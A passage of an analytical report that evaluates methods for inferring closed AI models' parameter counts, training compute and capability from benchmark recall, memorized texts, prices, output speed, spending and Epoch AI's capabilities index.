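Most of these intervals overlap, so the table can't reliably rank neighbouring models. The largest estimates are also extrapolations, since no calibration model has more than 1.6 trillion parameters. Individual estimates can be badly wrong, as two open models from DeepSeek show. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score implies 1.5 trillion. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but its score without reasoning implies only 181 billion, about an eighth of the estimate for V4 Flash.

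Imputing compute from benchmarks gives estimates that are too high for newer models, but this method avoids that problem. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual recall was hardly better in newer models than in older ones of the same size. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about two percentage points a month at a given size. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis of factual recall with several statistical controls and also found no meaningful improvement over time.

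### How scoring rules change the estimates

In the first version, Li put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that much of this figure came from the scoring. Li had deducted a point for each wrong answer, and the code raised any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Small models guess a lot on hard questions, so this floor raised their scores most. It narrowed the gap in scores between small and large models, so each extra point of accuracy implied a larger increase in size. Ten extra percentage points multiplied the estimate by 4.8 with the floor, compared with about 2.3 without it.

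The two replicators also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about researchers who share a name with someone else. After both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the drop as evidence that the estimates depend too much on choices of method, and did not claim that the new figure was the model's true size.

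Li largely agreed, writing in a reply to the post that an AI agent and Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Under the alternative scoring rules and calibration sets that Li listed, estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters.

The revised version leaves out 89 flawed questions and doesn't penalize wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant. This resolves the mismatch between paper and code, but it doesn't establish that scoring without a penalty is right. Deducting a quarter of a point fits the open models slightly better and raises the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning from 538 billion to 761 billion parameters. Deducting two points, with the floor, fits them about as well as no deduction and gives 1.5 trillion. Since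 the fit to the open models doesn't determine which rule to use, the uncertainty is wider than the factor of 3.2, which covers only the scatter around a single fitted line.

The project's software instructions add further inconsistencies. In a July 2026 copy, Pine AI gives a calibration line with a slope of 0.149 and an intercept of 0.218. On that line, Fable 5's score would imply almost 9 trillion parameters. The example output for GPT-4.1 shows 400 billion, less than a fifth of the figure in the table. These numbers may be left over from earlier versions, but anyone quoting an estimate from this project should say which version produced it.

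### Refusals, training data and borrowed knowledge

Under the revised scoring, a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the fifth-tier questions, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. The overall score fell from 72.6% to 51.1%, which lowers the estimated size from 1.1 trillion parameters to about 49 billion. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been smaller, but a twentyfold reduction is hard to believe.

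Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, so the two presumably have the same number of parameters. But with reasoning switched on, Li's formula gives about 210 billion for Opus 4 and 850 billion for Opus 4.1. Li sensibly treats the estimates for models that often decline to answer as lower bounds. The estimate for GPT-4.1 is biased upward, because the model almost always guesses instead of declining and gets credit for its lucky guesses.

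Training data can weaken the link between size and knowledge even when a model answers every question. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models of the same size trained on ordinary and on anonymized text. With 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text correctly answered 34.7% of the questions on LAMA, a test of factual recall, and the one trained on anonymized text 3.9%. Commercial developers are unlikely to go that far, but they choose different mixtures of text. This may be why GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai with 358 billion parameters, scores like a model three times its size. One commenter on the replication expects developers to devote less training to obscure facts and more to synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, the method will increasingly underestimate size.

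A search tool would completely break the link between a model's size and its answers, because the model could look the answers up. Li thinks this isn't happening, since no model answers more than about 28% of the seventh tier. That is decent evidence against routine searching, but it doesn't rule out occasional use. Developers could also manipulate the result, because the questions are public, by training a model on the answers or instructing it to decline more often. Pine AI lists notes on how cheaply this could be done and on a second version of the estimator, with an interval for refusals and held-out questions.

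Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, is probably less of a problem for estimating size. Other commenters wondered whether it would make the small model appear too large. But the small model still has to fit the facts into its own parameters, and two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 show no consistent inflation. The one with 70 billion parameters is estimated at 119 billion, close to the 113 billion estimated for Llama 3.3 70B, the model DeepSeek built it from. The one with 32 billion is estimated at 16 billion.

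### Memorized passages from famous texts

Testing models on texts that nearly every developer's model has seen can reduce the problem of different training data. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how well models continue passages from 37 works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The study separates the absolute problem of estimating a model's parameter count from the relative problem of deciding whether one model is larger than another by more than a chosen percentage.

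For each text, Nikolić took 100 random passages at each of six lengths, from four to 24 words, and asked the model for the next word. Each passage went into five differently worded prompts and counted as correct if the model answered at least one correctly. Nikolić recorded the accuracy for every text and length, both before and after subtracting the model's average accuracy on four obscure works. The subtraction is meant to separate memorization from general skill at predicting text. This produced 444 numbers per model.

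To estimate size, Nikolić used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of those numbers along which the models differ most. This gives each model a single index, z. Among 19 open-weight models that use all their parameters on every token, known as dense models, the best fit was

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z),

so an index of 2 corresponds to about 142 billion parameters. The fit had an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

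To test whether one model is larger than another, Nikolić took the difference between their accuracies on each text and averaged these differences. If neither model had an advantage, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test flips the signs of the differences and checks how often this produces a total as large as the real one. It treats each text as one unit, because a model that does well on *Hamlet* at one passage length will do well on it at the others. Across all 342 ordered pairs of the dense models, about 90% of the test's positive results were correct, and it detected a similar share of the truly larger models.

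Nikolić supports the assumption of similar exposure by showing that models agree on which famous texts are easiest to continue, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ranking of only four texts is bound to be unstable.

The method is less precise for mixture-of-experts models, so Nikolić gives only lower bounds for them. Each bound is the higher of half the estimated size and the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats. Nikolić reports valid bounds for all 16 open models tested, ranging from 11% to 86% of the true size. The 86% case appears to be a mistake, because Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters (eight times 22 billion), but the Mixtral model it is based on has 141 billion in total. The bound of 151 billion is therefore slightly too high.

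The lower bounds for closed models include 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Gemini 3 Flash, and 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. A model can be much larger than its lower bound. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro also has a bound of 111 billion, but Nikolić lists its true size as 1 trillion. The identical bounds for the three OpenAI models therefore can't support Nikolić's interpretation that the company stopped increasing model size.

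The bounds are compatible with Li's much larger estimates, but the two methods rank models differently. Li's formula gives a larger size for GPT-4.1 than for Claude Opus 4.6, whereas Nikolić finds a signal about seven times as large for Claude Opus 4.6 as for GPT-4.1. Differences in how readily the models guess could explain some of this discrepancy. Nikolić's method also requires turning reasoning off, so it can't be used on OpenAI's o-series or Google's Gemini Pro models.

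### From size to compute and capability

Even an accurate size estimate would leave training compute uncertain, because factual recall mainly reflects total parameters, while the six-times rule uses active parameters. In Li's data, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores among mixture-of-experts models, and active parameters account for 41%. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this exaggerates the difference, since most of the models have similar active parameter counts. Prediction error is only about 13% higher with active parameters than with total parameters.

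Suppose that Claude Fable 5 has between 1.1 and 11 trillion parameters and uses 4–10% of them per token, roughly the range between the open models Inkling and Sarvam-105B. It would then have between 44 billion and 1.1 trillion active parameters. Pretraining on an assumed 30 trillion tokens would have taken between 7.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This 25-fold range doesn't account for uncertainty about the number of tokens or for any reinforcement learning. It extends from below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to about 20 times that threshold.

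Size is also a poor guide to capability. Li's estimate falls from 2.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5 Pro to 0.6 trillion for GPT-5.2 Pro, but Epoch AI scores the newer model higher on its capability index, at 155.1 against 150.3. Epoch AI also scores Claude Opus 4.7 slightly above Opus 4.6, at 156.3 against 155.6, although its estimated size is less than half as large. The estimates may have fallen partly because the newer models refuse more questions. More inference compute can also raise capability without adding stored facts. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder problems, scores less than one percentage point above GPT-5.5 on Li's test.

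## Using price, speed and spending as evidence of scale

Developers that keep a model's size secret still publish its price, and anyone with an account can measure how fast it writes. Spending figures sometimes emerge from executives' remarks, leaked documents and stock market filings. All of these depend partly on scale, but also on things outsiders can't observe, such as how many users share a chip.

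### What a token costs to produce

Developers quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input, the text a model reads, and a higher one for output, the text it writes. To write a token, a chip has to load the model's active parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, treats the two steps as simultaneous, so the slower one sets the cost. The chip time per output token is the larger of

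bytes of parameters ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth) and 2 × active parameters ÷ operations per second.

Batch size is the number of requests a chip processes together, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can load data. Each time the chip loads the model's parameters, it uses them for every request in the batch.

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters stored in one byte each, and runs on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, loads 8 terabytes per second and sustains 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Loading the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds. A million output tokens cost about $10.40 if the chip serves one request at a time, and about $0.10 if it serves 100. Beyond 125 requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the cost levels off at about $0.08. Batch size alone can therefore change the cost more than a hundredfold.

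In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count also affects the cost, because different requests use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a single request uses about 3% of the experts at each step, but a batch of 100 requests uses about 96%.

Developers then add a profit margin. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers gross margins of 40% to 80% when estimating Anthropic's computing power. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. For the same production cost, a token would sell for three times as much at an 80% margin as at a 40% margin.

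Open-weight models can be used to test how well price tracks size, because their parameter counts are public and several companies compete to host the same model. In 2024 the host Fireworks sold Llama 3 8B for $0.20 per million tokens and Llama 3 70B for $0.90. Multiplying the smaller model's size by the ratio of the prices gives 36 billion parameters for the larger one, about half the true number. Erdil estimates that the hosts charged less than twice what the chips cost to rent, an unusually thin margin.

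The relation is much looser between different designs. Erdil's fuller model, which includes communication between chips, gives these costs on Nvidia's H100 at $2 an hour:

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Cost per million tokens | Cost per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | $0.27 | 0.4 cents |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | $1.31 | 0.3 cents |
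| Mixtral 8x22B | 39 billion | 141 billion | $0.54 | 1.4 cents |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | $1.10 | 3.0 cents |

The two Llama models, both dense, cost nearly the same per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many active parameters as Llama 3 70B but costs four times as much to run. These are modelled costs at speeds customers would plausibly choose, and Mixtral's is calculated for 16-bit numbers while the others are for 8-bit. Even so, cost per active parameter varies tenfold, which makes price a poor guide to size when the designs are unknown.

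### Was Claude Mythos five times larger?

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organizations. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25 at the time, and some commentators inferred that Mythos was about five times as large. Price is most informative when one developer sells both models, since the chips and margins are more likely to be similar. Even then, the size estimate depends heavily on which prices one compares.

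| Comparison | Price ratio | Implied ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 5 | 25 |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 2 | 4 |

The last column assumes that price is proportional to active parameters and that developers increase training text in step with size, so compute grows with the square of size. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the same relationship, equating a model ten times larger with 100 times the training compute. Squaring also magnifies errors, so if the size inferred from price is double the true size, the compute estimate is four times too high.

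The ratio of 1.7 uses the price of Opus before November 2025, when Anthropic cut it by two-thirds, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The ratio of two for Mythos 5 follows from another cut, as Anthropic launched that model as an upgrade to Mythos Preview at $10 and $50, less than half the Preview's price. The next version in the table starts at $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

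Anthropic has not said whether Mythos 5 is smaller than the Preview. If the two are the same size, most of the original price reflected something other than size, perhaps a shortage of chips or the lack of a comparable rival. Newer servers, which pool more memory across their chips, also make very large mixture-of-experts models cheaper to run. The prices suggest that Mythos is larger than Opus, but they don't establish that it is five times as large.

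### How the 2026 price cuts affect such inferences

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices repeatedly between July and September 2026. These entries come from the timeline in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). A cache read is input that the model has already processed and the developer has stored, such as the earlier turns of a conversation.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cache read |
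|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $0.50 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.10 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $1 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 |
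| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.10 |

A model's price can change without any change in its size. GPT-5.6 Luna cost a fifth as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on 29 July and a twenty-fifth as much the next day. The models had the same names and presumably the same parameters, but an estimate of Luna's size based on its price relative to Sol's would have fallen by a factor of five.

Competition is part of the explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) places the July cut in the context of competition with cheaper Chinese developers, and Woolf notes that at its old price Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices also converge on round numbers. Forkast, a news site, found Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro all at exactly $2 per million input tokens. Three companies with different chips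 and designs are unlikely to have the same costs, so $2 looks like a market price.

The cost of serving models fell too, though not necessarily because the models shrank. In June, before any of these price cuts, The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reported a large saving at OpenAI. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5" and that its price reflects this. Developers rarely link price and compute so directly, but the saving could come from fewer active parameters, a more efficient attention mechanism, shorter number formats or better software.

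The same model can also have several prices. Anthropic's rate card lists input to Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million tokens, $5 for customers who accept delayed batch processing, and $11 for processing only in the United States. Woolf describes GPT-6 Astra as similar in size to Fable 5.1. Neither developer has published a size, and although the two models cost the same for both input and output, that is weak evidence for the claim.

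Price is more useful for setting an upper limit. A chip processes the tokens of a prompt together, so arithmetic usually determines the cost of input. With the $3 chip from the earlier example, GPT-6 Luna's input price of $0.10 per million tokens covers the arithmetic for at most about 120 billion active parameters. The model could be larger only if OpenAI sold at a loss or had cheaper computing. But at a price of $5, the same calculation allows 6 trillion active parameters, which rules out very little.

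### Timing how fast a model writes

Memory bandwidth limits speed as well as cost. A model writes one token after another, and in the simplest setup the chip has to load the active parameters again for each. If a chip loads 8 terabytes per second and the active parameters take up 100 gigabytes, one stream (a single answer to a single user) can run at no more than

8,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 100 gigabytes per token = 80 tokens per second.

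The same calculation can be run backwards to estimate size from speed. A model that generates 80 tokens per second on one such chip has at most 100 gigabytes of active parameters. That is at most 100 billion parameters at one byte each, 50 billion at two bytes or 200 billion at half a byte, but developers of closed models rarely say which format they use.

In practice, developers spread a large model over several chips. Each chip loads only a share of the parameters, but the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer. In a simple version of Erdil's model, with 80 layers and n chips, the example takes

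12.5 ÷ n + 0.64 × (√n − 1) milliseconds per token.

One chip gives 80 tokens per second and eight give about 370. Speed is close to its peak with twelve chips, at about 380, and falls to about 210 with 64 because the exchanges take so long. An observer who doesn't know the number of chips could therefore be wrong by almost a factor of five.

Batching makes a model's size even harder to infer from its speed. In the simple formula, each user's speed is the same at any batch size up to 125 requests per chip, so speed doesn't reveal how many users share the cost. At 250 requests, the time needed for arithmetic halves each user's speed to 40 tokens per second. In a mixture-of-experts model, larger batches also slow each stream because they use more experts.

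Speculative decoding, by contrast, makes a model look smaller than it is. A small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those that pass a statistical test. If each draft token has an 80% chance of acceptance and the small model drafts four at a time, the large model yields about three tokens per pass. If drafting a token takes a tenth as long as running the large model, the speed roughly doubles, to about 170 tokens per second on one chip, and the 100-gigabyte model looks like a 47-gigabyte one. This is a practical problem, because Erdil found that the leading host served Llama 3 70B faster than the model of inference costs allowed without such a technique.

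For dense models that developers run as fast as their hardware permits, the time per token grows roughly with the square root of size. Google's PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, which is close to this rule. Under the rule, a model half as fast is about four times as large, so a modest error in speed causes a large error in estimated size. Speed is an even less reliable guide to size when models differ in design. Erdil calculates a top speed of 215 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 and 189 for Llama 3 70B, although DeepSeek-V3 has almost ten times as many total parameters.

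Developers also sell speed separately. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 has a fast mode that writes 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. For the same model, a size estimate based on speed and the square-root rule would be six times smaller in fast mode, while an estimate based on price would be twice as large.

### Converting a training cost into compute

A training cost is closer to what regulators and forecasters want to know, because developers pay for chip time and chip time performs operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a conversion that can be rearranged as

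training compute ≈ dollars ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × useful operations per second.

Suppose a developer spends $30 million at $2 per chip-hour, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The money buys 15 million chip-hours, or 5.4 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, which gives a total of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Denain and Wu assume prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for Nvidia's H800, which peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With those prices and Epoch AI's 15–35% utilization for pretraining, $30 million buys between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result can fall on either side of 10²⁵ even when the cost is exact. (Some laws count training cost or revenue directly, which avoids this conversion.)

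The cost figure is seldom exact. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, rests on Anthropic's comments that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". At the price per FLOP in the example, that range corresponds to about $15 million to $140 million. Most people wouldn't call $140 million "a few tens of millions", so the upper end makes sense only if Anthropic paid less per FLOP than the example assumes.

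Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by combining a known training cost with the chip rental price charged by Scaleway, a French cloud company. This estimate has a firmer basis because it starts from a specific sum and a published price, though Epoch AI gives both models the same "low-precision" label. It is also sensitive to the chip price, and a price 10% higher would lower it to 10²⁵ FLOP.

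A stated cost may also include data processing and trial runs, as IBM's figure for Granite does, and analysts have to subtract these before converting the cost to compute. A compute estimate based on market rents can also be wrong when the developer owns its chips or gets a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it.

### From a company's total to a single model

Epoch AI also estimates how much computing power each leading developer uses for research, training and serving customers. It measures this in H100 equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100. The estimates include chips a developer rents from others, but they include a parent company's chips only if its AI lab uses them.

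The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI adjusts for rounding and for the chance that the figure includes cooling, then divides the power among generations of Nvidia chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales. The mix matters because an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, while the newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times the work. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100 equivalents, between the 1.3 million that 1.9 gigawatts would power if all the chips were H100s and the 2.3 million if all were GB200s.

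Spending provides a check on the estimate of OpenAI's chip count from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates the rate of spending at the end of 2025 and divides it by the price of a chip-hour, which gives 1.64 million chips. This is close to the estimate from power, which is encouraging because the two calculations need different assumptions. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 chips from power and 506,000 from spending.

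| Developer | Main evidence | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figure | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | A rival's estimate of its power | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |

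Anthropic's figure relies on a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for chips made by Amazon and Google. For DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents, had about 69% of them running, and gave 46% of the running chips to DeepMind, though that last share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

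These totals are very weak evidence of any one model's scale. If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million H100 equivalents for 90 days at 35% utilization, it could have performed about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI attributes only about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 to research and development, and most of that does not go to final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated the share for final runs at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, from stock market filings, at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

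If OpenAI's 2024 share still held, about 5% of the fleet's work would go to final runs. Over 90 days that is roughly 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, split among all the models OpenAI was training. Final runs' true share of operations may be higher than their share of spending, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Anthropic is the clearest example of how much a developer's total compute can exceed what it uses to train a model. At 35% utilization, its 1.19 million H100 equivalents could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models, in under three days. Growth in total compute is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Much of that could go to running existing models for customers. Knowing how developers divide their compute would help more than having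 a better estimate of the total, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of that division.

### Cost per completed task

The price per token also differs from the cost of a task, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same work. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, but *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that typical workloads cost about 40% less. If lower token use explained the whole difference, Opus 5.5 would use about 25% fewer tokens than Opus 5. But some of the saving probably comes from cache reads, whose price Anthropic cut by 60%.

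Cache prices can greatly affect the cost of running agents, which reread a long history at every step. A coding job with 10 million tokens of cache reads, 200,000 of new input and 100,000 of output costs $17 on Fable 5. The same job costs $9.50 on Fable 5.1, which has the same input and output prices but a cache rate of $0.25 per million tokens instead of $1.

Task costs can rise even when token prices stay the same or fall. Opus 4.7 cost 30–40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token rates, according to The Decoder. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5.2 at $26.54 per task on its Intelligence Index at maximum effort, against $12.99 for Fable 5.1, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs. Fable 5.2's token prices are 20% lower, so it must have used about two and a half times as many tokens if the mix of input and output was similar.

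Token price is weak evidence of a model's size, but it is better than cost per task, which also depends on how many tokens the model writes, and that number varies with its training and effort setting. Cost per task is more useful for comparing what models can do because it includes the inference compute behind each result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model performs at Fable 5.1's level on most work. Opus 5.5's input and output tokens cost 60% less than Fable 5.1's, but on the Intelligence Index it cost $10.04 per task, only 23% less than Fable 5.1.

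## Putting models on one capability scale

The direct way to compare two models' capabilities is to give both the same test, but a test can only separate models within a limited range of ability. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A benchmark can also be too hard. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but as Ho and colleagues point out, both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

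Benchmarks measure capability less precisely well before scores reach the maximum. *A benchmark is a sensor*, which fits a simplified model to Epoch AI's data, estimates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath locates a model on Epoch AI's capability scale to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% locates it only to within four points. The estimate is less precise at 95% because the S-shaped curve relating score to capability is about five times flatter there.

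### Linking models that share no test

Item response theory gets around these limits by combining many tests. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had sat different exams, and it estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to models and whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

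A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on Epoch AI's scale, 145.4. But to go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points on that scale for WeirdML and only about 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

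To get from a score s to a capability, one runs the formula backwards:

capability = difficulty + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ slope.

Suppose that model A has a score only on benchmark X, model C only on benchmark Y, and model B on both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and X has a difficulty of 0. On X, A scores 73% and B scores 88%. Since ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) is about 1 and ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) is about 2, A has a capability of 1 and B has a capability of 2. B scores 50% on Y, so the difficulty of Y must equal B's capability, 2. C scores 73% on Y, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 3. C is therefore two units ahead of A, although they have no benchmark in common. The formula also predicts that A would score about 27% on Y and C about 95% on X.

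This comparison depends entirely on B. If B's true level on X were 85% and a few lucky answers had raised its score to 88%, its capability would be about 1.7, and the estimate for C would be about 0.3 too high. The example also assumes the slopes. With a slope of 2 for Y, C would be only half a unit ahead of B. Four scores aren't enough to determine the slopes, because five unknowns remain even after the scale's zero and unit are chosen. A real index needs scores from many models on several of the same benchmarks.

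### From the Rosetta Stone paper to the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three or fewer scores. The scores cover only a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but there are about five scores for each quantity to estimate. The researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. They then searched for the values that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

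On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used no release dates or compute figures, so the researchers did not build this steady rise into the scale. They think the scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which almost every model still scores near zero. Their error bars show how far a value can move before the fit's error grows by 5%, so they measure sensitivity and can't be read as probabilities.

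The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one unit in the paper about 24 ECI points. Benchmarks that the leading models have saturated, such as WinoGrande and the general-knowledge test MMLU, remain in the index because they are still needed to score older models. Each update refits all the scores together, so a model's score can change without any new result for that model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.6 in one version of the data and 155.0 in another.

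In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Until then it found the single set of capabilities and difficulties that best fit the data, and obtained intervals by refitting to 500 random resamples. The new, Bayesian method starts from a very wide range of possible values and finds the combinations that make the observed scores plausible. This produces several thousand complete sets of values. A model's ECI is its average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

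The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, assuming less noise near the ends of the score range. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from a prediction of 50% by 10 percentage points, they should differ from a prediction of 95% by about 4.4 points. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects.

Switching the ECI to a Bayesian model moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists the main benefits as better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

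One weakness of the revision is how it handles perfect scores. Its noise distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI enters perfect scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of cutoff affects the results. A score of 99.9% means 999 right answers for each wrong one, while 99% means only 99, so 99.9% is much stronger evidence of high capability, even though either number could stand for the same perfect result. The choice would hardly have mattered under the old method, which minimized squared differences in score.

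### The current leaders and the odds between them

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which now shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The intervals in Epoch AI's data of 1 September, which come from the older method, show roughly how precise such scores are. The table lists the two best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at that time and the best model from each of four other developers.

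| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
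| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |

The first four models are within 1.4 points of each other, and each has an interval about six points wide, so their order means little. The gap between Fable 5 and Google's best model is larger, at 5.4 points, or between four and five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

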